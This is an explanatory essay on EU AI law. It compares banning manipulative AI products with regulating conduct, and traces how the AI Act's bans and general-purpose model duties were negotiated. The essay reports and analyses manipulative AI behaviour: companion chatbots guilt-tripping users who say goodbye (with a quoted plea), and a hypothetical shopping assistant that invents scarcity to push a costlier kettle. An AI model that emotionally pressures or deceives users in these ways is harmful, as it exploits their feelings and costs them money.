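# Banning manipulative AI products or regulating AI conduct

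## Bans, conduct rules and general-purpose models

In AI law, manipulation means influence that works by impairing a person's ability to make an informed choice. Lawmakers have two basic tools to stop AI systems from manipulating people. A *product ban* forbids selling or using a kind of AI application, defined by what it does, where people use it, or both. One example is a law that keeps emotion-reading software out of offices. A *conduct rule* leaves the product lawful but forbids or requires certain behaviour by its maker, its user or the system itself. A law that forbids a shop to lie to its customers is a conduct rule, whether the lie comes from a salesman, a leaflet or a chatbot.

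The European Union uses both bans and conduct rules. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies across all sectors, prohibits a short list of AI practices and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Older EU consumer law covers how businesses treat buyers, whether or not they use AI. The United States relies mostly on general consumer protection law, though some states have added statutes on companion chatbots, which are chatbots offered or used for a continuing, human-like personal relationship.

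### One model, many uses

Product bans suit tools with a single purpose. Ten years ago, a company that wanted to detect anger in phone calls needed software built for that purpose. The software's name, manual and sales brochure all described what it did, so an inspector could classify it without watching anyone use it.

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, gives this versatility as the reason such models matter for innovation, in its guidelines for their developers. But the same voice model may transcribe a call, translate it, draft a follow-up email and, if asked, guess which speaker was angry. If the vendor advertises only the transcription, a ban on emotion-recognition products has no obvious target, because nobody sold the model as one. A ban on the model itself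 would also take away the transcription and translation.

A conduct rule does not require anyone to sort products in advance. Its difficulty comes later. Somebody has to establish what the system wrote to a particular person, whether that crossed the line and often what effect it had, and a general-purpose model writes something different in every conversation. (Legal theorists know this as the trade between precise rules, which cost more to write, and vague standards, which cost more to apply.)

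### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

The AI Act divides responsibility by role. *Article 3* defines a *provider* as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. A *deployer* is an organisation or person using an AI system under their authority, other than for private purposes. A retailer that commissions a shopping assistant and runs it on its website under its own brand is both. A call centre that subscribes to someone else's transcription service is only a deployer, and a person chatting with a bot at home is neither.

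A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider has in mind, as shown by the provider's own instructions, marketing and technical documents. Much depends on this concept. For instance, software counts as an emotion recognition system under the Act only if its purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from biometric data, such as data drawn from the face or voice. Because the provider writes the documents that establish the purpose, it doesn't cover a customer's use of a general tool for something those documents never mention. The Act calls use outside the intended purpose *reasonably foreseeable misuse* when it may result from predictable human behaviour.

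The Commission has closed part of the gap in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret "use" in the Act's bans to cover any misuse, foreseeable or not, that amounts to a prohibited practice. An employer who uses a bought-in tool to infer staff emotions therefore breaks the ban even if the vendor's terms exclude that use, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The standard for vendors is looser. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, says they should not market systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way or attract prohibited uses. It also notes that the Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems, which the text of the bans does not single out. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret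 the Act authoritatively.

The Act's bans apply to AI systems, while a separate chapter puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Adding an interface to a model creates an AI system, according to the European Commission's online answers about AI agents. If that system is open to many uses, the Act calls it a general-purpose system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. A company that builds a shopping assistant on another firm's model can therefore fall under a ban, while the model's developer is responsible only for the model.

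### Persuasion and its neighbours

A ban on reading emotions at work can do without a theory of manipulation. Most other rules in this area cannot, because they have to separate manipulation from ordinary salesmanship. Take a chatbot that sells washing machines:

- *Persuasion.* The chatbot points out that the dearer machine uses less water, and it shows the test results. The customer can check the reason and weigh it.
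- *Deception.* The chatbot cites a test victory that never happened, and the customer comes away with a false belief.
- *Manipulation.* Each time a new father hesitates, the chatbot replies that parents who love their babies do not economise on hygiene. He has nothing to fact-check. The message works through guilt.
- *Exploitation of a weakness.* The chatbot infers from the conversation that the customer is deep in debt and steers her to a costly instalment plan, because people in her position tend to accept.

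The bans are in Article 5 of the Act, which treats exploitation separately from manipulation. The ban on exploitation covers only weaknesses that stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Researchers distinguish persuasion, manipulation and deception in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as the broad category. Manipulation is the harmful part of it, where the influencer deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, and deception is a special case of manipulation. The paper separates these from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are arranged. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a narrower test, under which a persuader acts as though the claim is true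 and a deceiver does not. This test can be applied by observing only a system's behaviour. But it was designed to detect deception, and could miss the guilt-tripping of the new father.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion" that appeals to reason and emotions, so long as it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. Concealment therefore seems to matter more than emotional appeal in distinguishing manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, because it hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive weak points to get past deliberate scrutiny. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, so the meaning of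 any statute that uses the word is open to the same disagreement.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the wrong that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy, so every attempt involves it. *Outcome harm* occurs only when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is aimed more at outcome harm, since it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, while a rule that simply outlaws certain sales tactics is aimed more at process harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before a model's release need to cover process harm as well, partly because the model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe at that stage.

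### What a rule attaches to

Most laws fall somewhere between a pure product ban and a pure conduct rule. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that even the AI Act's bans prohibit practices, such as marketing or using a system that does a particular thing, rather than a technology. It helps to sort the rules by what they apply to.

| The rule attaches to | Example | What an authority examines |
|---|---|---|
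| A function in a place | The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | What the system infers, and where |
| A technique with a harmful effect | The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | How the system influenced someone, and the harm |
| An output produced without safeguards | The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images | What the system readily produces, and the provider's precautions |
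| A model's overall risk | The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | How the developer assesses and reduces the risk |
| A trader's conduct | The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | How the business treated consumers |

The emotion recognition ban is the closest to a pure product ban, and the consumer directive is the closest to a pure conduct rule. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

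The image ban belongs in this range because of how legislators drafted it, although it does not concern influencing people's choices (its text uses "manipulating" images to mean altering them). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban either by intending a system to make such images or by marketing one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition can apply to a general image generator even if its marketing never mentions nudity.

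### When the rules took effect

The AI Act came into application in stages, and its first draft predates ChatGPT.

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the Act.
- 2024: the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it, and it enters into force on 1 August.
- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans start to apply, among them those on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities and on emotion recognition at work and in education.
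- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models start to apply. National authorities can now enforce the bans, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the model duties begin.
- 2 December 2026: the new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, start to apply. The Commission counts them together as the ninth prohibited practice on its *AI Act* overview page.

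Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were also due in August 2026. That July, the European Union postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the choice between the tools concrete. Each involves a general-purpose model whose developer never advertised the behaviour in question.

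In case A, a call centre subscribes to a general voice model to transcribe and summarise its calls. A manager types a question asking which staff sounded frustrated that week, and the model gives her a list of names. The employer's position looks fairly settled, because *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives call centres that track employees' emotions with webcams and voice recognition as an example of what the Act forbids. The vendor's position is less clear, because it sold a transcription tool and the whole offence consists of one typed question and its answer.

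In case B, a user has come to treat a general chatbot as a companion. When he types that he is going to bed, the chatbot begs him to stay. This does happen in apps built for companionship. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six of them in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The researchers had another AI model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye and classified the app's answer. They did this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. About a fifth of the manipulative answers implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative answers. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that design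 intent shapes the behaviour, which is plausible, but one app is weak evidence.

The audit covered companion apps and deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so it gives no rate for case B. The case is also hard to classify. A plea like "I need you" is open emotional pressure, but it is also false if the software has no needs. Perhaps nobody at the company wrote the line or asked for it.

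In case C, a retailer has built a shopping assistant on a general-purpose model and instructed it to raise the average value of an order. A shopper asks for a basic kettle. The assistant recommends a more expensive one and says only two are left at this price, though the warehouse holds four hundred. She spends forty euros more than she had planned. This is deception, and an old trick. When the Commission published its guidelines, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick people into spending money. But according to DLA Piper, the guidelines in principle exclude applications that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a loss of forty euros may well fall short of that. Akbulut and colleagues raise the complication that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, and a single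 assistant can repeat the same false claim to every visitor.

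## What the theory of rules and standards predicts

Legal theorists call "do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges how someone drove on a particular road.

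Product bans and conduct rules don't correspond exactly to rules and standards. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation, but somebody still has to decide case by case what counts as manipulation and as significant harm. A conduct rule can be a standard ("treat customers fairly") or a precise rule ("do not give a false stock figure"). So some arguments for or against bans are really about precision.

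Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more each time someone uses it, whether a company's lawyer is checking a plan or a judge is deciding a case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if it is used often enough. In a hypothetical example, if a precise rule cost €2 million more to write than a standard but saved €500 per use, it would recover the extra cost after 4,000 uses.

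Rules become less worthwhile as cases become more varied. One clause covers 10,000 cases if they all involve the same trick. But if the cases are spread evenly across fifty different tricks, and each trick needs its own clause at a cost of €2 million, then each clause covers 200 cases and saves only €100,000.

General-purpose models give legislators reasons to use both rules and standards. The false stock claim in case C is the same for every visitor, which favours a precise rule against it. But the same model can also produce a form of pressure that no legislator has thought of, which only a standard will cover.

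Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided later.

### Control before harm or after it

A related choice is whether the state should control a risky activity in advance through safety regulation or make people pay afterward for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run.

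Developers' knowledge of their own products mostly favours liability. A chatbot's developer can study test results and logs that no ministry sees, though even the developer cannot list every use of a general model. Ability to pay varies, since a large developer can cover a big judgment but the maker of a small companion app might close instead.

The most serious problem with using liability against manipulation seems to be that victims may not sue. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that liability suits harms that victims notice for themselves. It fails when the loss is smaller than the cost of suing. A shopper who overspent by forty euros on a kettle because of a false claim of shortage may never learn that the claim was false, and wouldn't go to court over it if she did. Administrative costs favour liability, since it costs money only when harm occurs, while regulation usually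 costs money more often. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits incur a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives.

A product ban is regulation in advance. A conduct rule is only roughly like liability, because a public authority can often act on it without waiting for a victim. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither regulation nor liability is always better and that using both is generally advantageous, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of liability weakens when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

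### What a ban gains and loses

The figures in this comparison are invented. A narrow tool detects emotions in phone calls, and 60% of its uses are harmful. A general model performs thousands of tasks, and 0.1% of its uses are harmful. Each harmful use causes €10 of harm, and each legitimate use brings €5 of benefit.

| | Narrow tool | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 1 million | 1 billion |
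| Harmful uses | 600,000 | 1 million |
| Harm a ban averts | €6 million | €10 million |
| Benefit a ban destroys | €2 million | €4,995 million |
| Net result of a ban | gain of €4 million | loss of €4,985 million |

The general model does more total harm than the narrow tool, but banning it would lose far more benefit than the harm it would prevent. If a share *h* of uses is harmful, a ban does more good than harm when the harm of a bad use, divided by the benefit of a good one, exceeds (1 − *h*)/*h*. That threshold is about 0.67 for the narrow tool and 999 for the general model, so a harmful use of the general model would have to do almost €5,000 of damage to justify a ban.

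That is possible. If an ordinary answer is worth ten cents rather than five euros, the threshold falls to about €100, and some manipulation costs its victims far more than that. But lawmakers rarely have to choose between banning a general model and doing nothing. A rule that targets the million harmful uses can prevent much of the same harm and preserve most of the benefit, if its safeguards don't block too many innocent requests.

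The table's figures also hold only if users cannot switch to another product. If customers of the banned emotion detector can ask a general model the same question, the ban prevents less than €6 million of harm.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and relabelling

A precise rule is *over-inclusive* when it forbids harmless as well as harmful conduct, and *under-inclusive* when it allows conduct that does the same damage as what it forbids. A flat ban on emotion-reading software in offices would forbid a program that helps an autistic employee follow the tone of a meeting. If the ban covered only faces and voices, it would allow a manager to use a model to infer moods from staff emails. Drafters can add exceptions and extra categories, but each one makes the law harder to write and to read.

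Companies can also move a product out of a forbidden category by renaming it. A vendor might change "anger detection" to "call quality score". Renaming is a fairly weak defense for a dedicated tool, because an inspector can open the software and see that it still scores anger. A general model can score anger whether or not the manual lists that feature, so the vendor only needs to remove it from the manual. A standard based on what happened to a particular employee is harder to escape by renaming, but it can be gamed in other ways. For example, a company can claim that better safeguards would have cost too much, and it knows its own costs better than the court does.

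### When a fine deters

In the simplest model, a company that breaks the law for money will stop when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. If a retailer earns €2 million a year from false stock warnings and has a 5% chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed €40 million. If better monitoring raises the chance to 25%, the fine only has to exceed €8 million.

The AI Act caps fines for breaking a ban at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A large retailer with a turnover of €400 million therefore risks at most €35 million. Even if the ban on manipulation covered false stock warnings, a 5% chance of that fine would give the retailer an expected cost of €1.75 million, which is less than the gain.

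A ban on openly sold products has an enforcement advantage because an authority can find offenders by reading their advertisements. Much of that advantage disappears when the forbidden function is one unadvertised ability of a general-purpose model and the evidence is in private conversations.

The calculation works less well when nobody chose the breach, as may be true of the pleading chatbot in case B, but the threat of paying damages can still make testing worthwhile. In Shavell's basic model, an injurer who spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*, and the social goal is to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Suppose that tests costing €300,000 would cut a chatbot's expected harm from €1 million to €200,000 a year. A developer that pays for all the harm will buy the tests. If only one victim in ten collects damages, the tests save the developer only €80,000, so it won't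 buy them. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of liability, which here means multiplying them by ten.

Higher penalties can lead to excessive caution when the legal line is unclear. Shavell, drawing on work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, notes that injurers may take too much care to avoid being mistakenly found negligent. A developer might remove all warmth from a chatbot, including warmth that helps lonely users. But companies may not calculate this carefully, and Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) reworks the comparison of rules and standards to take account of behavioural research.

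### Philosophers' definitions of manipulation

A precise rule against manipulation needs features that an inspector can check. Philosophers don't agree on what those features are.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator influences the decision without the person's awareness. In the paper's example, friends who parade martinis in front of you when you ought not to drink are tempting you openly, not manipulating you. If they secretly plan to put you off drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol, they are manipulating you, even if you drink less and are glad of it.

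The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose theory Susser and colleagues dispute, would probably reverse both verdicts. He holds that manipulation pushes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, which the martinis do and accurate articles about calories do not.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, instead calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein, a legal scholar, deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open to interpretation. Subliminal advertising is a clear case of manipulation, while redesigning a website to draw customers to the most expensive products is borderline. Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, proposes two changes to this definition to fit the view that what matters morally is people's welfare.

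In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein later calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. His example is telling readers how sad he will be, with two children and two dogs, if they dislike his book. But nothing about that plea is hidden. A chatbot that says "I need you" at bedtime makes much the same plea, and on the hidden-influence account it may not be manipulating anyone who recognizes the plea for what it is.

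Each definition depends on something that a transcript alone may not settle: what the user noticed, how much reflection was enough, or which emotion would have been appropriate. Sunstein concluded in 2015 that manipulation as such is exceptionally difficult to regulate, though he thought the case for a legal response is stronger when the manipulator's motives are more selfish and the bypassing is more successful. In the interview, he suggests that disclosure and social norms may sometimes be the better answer.

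Lawmakers can avoid having to define manipulation by regulating a specific practice. Sunstein's example is a requirement that a service that is easy to join also be easy to leave. An inspector can check this by counting clicks, without a theory of autonomy. Such a rule is under-inclusive, however, because it doesn't cover new forms of manipulation.

### The case for bans, and the replies

Bans make it clear what is illegal. A personnel manager who knows that emotion recognition is illegal at work doesn't need a lawyer to interpret "unfair", and a software company has a reason not to build the feature. This follows from Kaplow's point about information that is easy to obtain. One objection is that a ban becomes less clear once it covers general products, because the law then needs phrases such as "reasonably likely" or "adequate safeguards", which are standards. I find this objection persuasive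 for vendors but weak for employers, because the manager in case A can still know that she shouldn't ask the question.

A false warning that stock is low may change one purchase in fifty, and nobody can say which one. Lawmakers can avoid this problem of proof with either a ban or a conduct rule, by forbidding the practice without requiring each shopper to show what she would have bought otherwise. The blacklist in EU consumer law is a conduct rule that forbids certain commercial practices without requiring proof of their effect, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulation keeps a harm test.

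Supporters of bans can also reject the arithmetic. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances. If a worker has a right not to have her boss read her feelings, it doesn't matter how much money the reading earns. Sunstein also says the most strongly felt moral objections concern respect, not welfare. But a right against certain treatment doesn't by itself justify banning every tool capable of it. People have a right not to be defrauded, for example, but telephones are legal even though they can be used for fraud. The argument from rights strongly supports banning a practice, such as emotion-reading by employers, but only weakly supports taking a general model off the market.

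### What later evidence can test

The theory gives several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Bans should work best where both the function and the setting are easy to identify and lawful uses are few. Emotion recognition at work is a favourable case, so serious trouble there would count against bans elsewhere.
- As legislators extend bans to general systems, the texts should fill up with standards about safeguards and foreseeable use. A ban that stays precise and still catches general systems would be a counterexample.
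- Vendors should drop or rename forbidden functions in their marketing while the underlying models keep the ability.
- Authorities should win more cases over specific, recurring tricks than under broad prohibitions that require proof of harm.
- Where detection is rare, even large maximum fines should change little. If companies change course after a handful of modest penalties, the simple deterrence model leaves out something important, such as reputation.
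- Developers facing vague standards and high penalties should restrict some harmless behaviour as well.

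## How the AI Act's bans and model duties were negotiated

The European Commission had no plans to regulate AI when it set up an expert group in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for the technology. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the later move to legislation to legal gaps that the group pointed out, civil society's demands for binding duties and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Smuha also describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law. Such law starts from what a product is for, and much of the negotiation concerned behaviour and models that did not fit this approach.

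The Commission published its draft in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then each adopted their own version. The Council's first partial redraft is its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), and a Council document of the same title (2022) contains the position ministers adopted that December. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) shows its June 2023 amendments beside the Commission's wording. The institutions reached a deal in December 2023 and signed the text in June 2024.

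### From subliminal techniques to manipulation

The Commission's first ban on manipulation was narrow. It applied only to systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour and that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a toy whose voice assistant manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. The example fits the draft's second ban, on exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, better than it fits the word "subliminal", since the child can hear the toy.

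The first ban would not have covered the chatbot in case B, because its plea for the user to stay is on the screen in plain words. It would not have covered the false stock figure in case C either, because that figure is also on the screen, and losing forty euros is neither a physical nor a psychological harm.

| Text | Techniques | Link to behaviour | Harm | Weaknesses protected by the second ban |
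|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | "In order to" distort it | Physical or psychological | Age, physical or mental disability |
| Council, December 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant harm of any kind | Includes age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, and personality traits |
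| *Article 5* as adopted, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant harm of any kind | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation |

Negotiators dropped the requirement of intent first. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, asked governments for written comments on the opening articles, and eighteen replied. Its redraft of 29 November replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". The document doesn't show which governments wanted this. The change matters a great deal in case B, because the Commission's draft would have required an authority to show a purpose behind the pleading, and perhaps nobody at the company asked for it.

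The Council's redraft also changed the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles and guide its interpretation. Under the revised recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm, and small harms that build up over time could count. The redraft added people's "social or economic situation" to the weaknesses that a system may not exploit. Those words were in the Council's text a year and a half before Parliament voted, although the Future of Privacy Forum credits Parliament with adding them.

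In its final position of 2022, the Council still banned only subliminal techniques, although its recital was broader than the article. The recital described systems that deceive people by nudging them, and extended "subliminal" to cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, for instance through brain-machine interfaces or virtual reality. The Council also reassured advertisers that common and legitimate commercial practices would not in themselves count as manipulation.

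Parliament extended the ban to open manipulation and deception, but only where these techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines *material distortion* in almost the same words, so the central test in the AI Act's ban comes from a conduct rule. The directive requires no harm beyond the distorted purchase, whereas Parliament kept a separate harm requirement.

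Parliament's text covered more kinds of harm than the Council's but required the harm to be greater. The Council had deliberately left economic loss to the consumer directive, explaining in a recital that unfair practices causing financial harm were already illegal with or without AI. Parliament replaced "physical or psychological" with "significant", so financial loss could count but small losses of any kind could not. For the shopper in case C, the obstacle in 2021 was that the harm had to be physical or psychological, and now it is that the harm has to be significant.

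The final article combines Parliament's wording on techniques and significant harm with the Council's shorter list of weaknesses and its requirement that harm be "reasonably" likely. It omits Parliament's proposed protection against systems that exploit people's "known or predicted personality traits", such as an assistant that infers that a customer is anxious by temperament and exploits that anxiety. Such an assistant can still fall under the general ban on manipulation, but an authority would have to show that it used a manipulative technique and could not rely only on the exploited weakness.

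"Subliminal" is a fairly precise word, because an inspector can check whether an image flashes by too fast to see. "Appreciably", "significant" and "reasonably" all require judgement in each case. The theory of rules and standards predicts that legislators will add such words to bans as they extend them to general systems, and they did add them to this one. But they would probably have done so anyway, since extending a ban from hidden images to manipulation more broadly requires vaguer words, even for single-purpose software.

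### Emotion recognition

The Commission at first treated emotion recognition mainly as a matter of disclosure. Its draft grouped these systems with chatbots and deepfakes under transparency rules, which required anyone using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. A few police and border uses counted as high-risk. The draft would have let an employer read emotions from its workers' faces as long as it told them.

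Opposition to the draft came quickly. On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called in a joint opinion for a general ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for specified health and research uses. The next month the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* (2021) discussed such systems under the heading "Limited risk systems (supposedly)".

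Governments did not take up the idea. The Council's position of 2022 kept the disclosure approach and gave the duty to inform people a paragraph of its own. Parliament then voted for a ban in four settings: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Its recital gave scientific reasons:

- *Limited reliability.* People do not express an emotion through one common set of movements, and the same movement can go with different emotions.
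- *Lack of specificity.* Physical signs do not match emotion categories perfectly.
- *Limited generalisability.* Expression varies with culture and situation, and even within one person.

These reasons support a wider ban than the one Parliament adopted. If software can't tell anger from concentration in an office, it can't do so in a shop either, yet Parliament's ban didn't cover shops. The recital does, however, name the four settings as the places where the risk of abuse is greatest, which suggests a second reason for the ban: police and employers have power over the people they watch. An accurate emotion detector would answer the scientific objection, but workers might mind being watched by it even more.

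The final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. Recital 44 exempts systems marketed strictly for medical or safety reasons, such as those for therapeutic use. Parliament's clause had no exceptions, so the medical exemption is closer to what the data protection bodies had proposed in 2021. Police and border uses went back to the high-risk category, which permits them under conditions. Governments had already favoured looser rules for policing in 2022, when the Council removed crime analytics, deepfake detection by police and checks on travel documents from the high-risk list. They probably resisted the wider emotion recognition ban too, though the published texts do not prove it.

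Under the first draft of the AI Act in 2021, the call centre manager in case A who asked which staff sounded frustrated would at most have had to notify the staff, whereas asking the same question could break a ban under the final 2024 text.

### How general-purpose models entered

Most duties in the 2021 draft depended on a system's intended purpose. Software was high-risk, for example, if its maker intended it for sorting job applications. The draft had no obvious category for a model that could sort applications, write poems and translate menus.

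Slovenia's presidency resolved this by exempting such systems. The Council's 2021 redraft added an article that treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. In practice, the duties would have fallen on whoever gave the system a specific use. This followed the logic of product safety law, and it would have freed the companies best able to change how the models behave from those duties.

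France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed its predecessor's approach. Governments discussed a French text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency finished the work, and the Council's position of that December applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Because these systems lack a specific intended purpose, the Council redefined "intended purpose" in their case to mean possible use. The Commission would work out the details in a separate act, due within eighteen months of the law's entry into force.

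Under the same text, a provider owed none of these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded every high-risk use. The Council evidently saw how companies might abuse this exemption, because it required the exclusion to be in good faith and withdrew the exemption from providers with sufficient reason to expect misuse. Providers who learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps against it. In case A, the vendor of the voice model could have avoided the duties by writing "not for evaluating staff" in its manual, until it had good reason to think that call centres were using the model for that anyway.

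BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected even to this version. It argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach and would cut Europe off from useful systems, and it asked for a full impact assessment. The Council had promised a detailed assessment before the requirements took effect, but not before it adopted its position.

Governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, although ChatGPT often gets the credit for bringing the subject into the Act. The Council's text on general-purpose systems is dated 25 November 2022, five days before the launch. Smuha correctly writes that the spread of generative AI, especially after the launch, spurred the EU to add duties for model providers. ChatGPT seems to have changed the target of the duties and how urgent they looked.

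Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and document them, whatever products other companies built on top. Parliament also defined a general-purpose system by whether people could use it for things it was not specifically designed to do, rather than by whether its provider *intended* it to perform general functions, as the Council did. Parliament's definition is harder to avoid by rewriting a manual. The vote on the whole package was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's record of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

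Parliament also came close to writing a conduct rule for all AI. Its proposed Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles when developing or using AI systems or foundation models. One was that AI should serve people and respect their personal autonomy. A chatbot that exploits its users' guilt would be hard to reconcile with that principle, whatever its category. But Parliament added that the article created no new obligations for most systems. The final Act omits the article and mentions the principles only in a recital.

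In November 2023, a few weeks before the deal, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models themselves. They argued that the Act should regulate applications, since the risk lies in how people use the technology. Developers would instead publish a standard description of each model and follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Critics suspected that the paper was meant to shield France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two promising model developers.

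The weakness of this argument for regulating products by use is that the company building an application often cannot fix the model. A retailer can tell its shopping assistant not to lie about stock, but it did not train the model and may have no way to find out how often the instruction fails. The three governments had also accepted duties for general-purpose systems a year earlier, when the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the Council's position to ministers.

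The December compromise gave something to each side. All developers of general-purpose models must comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it. Developers can follow codes of practice to show that they comply, but the codes no longer replace binding duties. The compromise also settled the Act's division between bans for systems and duties for models.

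### Which criticisms the final text met

The Dutch organisation ALLAI wrote in *AIA in-depth #2* that the first draft's ban on manipulation was "limited to a very rare and narrow set of practices". The final text largely addresses that objection on techniques, but only partly on harm.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made more specific complaints in 2021. They objected to the requirement of intent, which later drafts dropped. They pointed out that manipulation can cause harm gradually, without any single event serious enough to count, and the Council's recital on accumulated harm addressed this within months. They also objected to a recital that ruled out presuming intent if the distortion came from factors outside the provider's control, because a company whose platform lets users influence one another could blame almost anything on its users. The Council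 narrowed this exception to factors that the provider or user could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. The texts do not show whether the drafters were responding to the two scholars or reached the same points independently.

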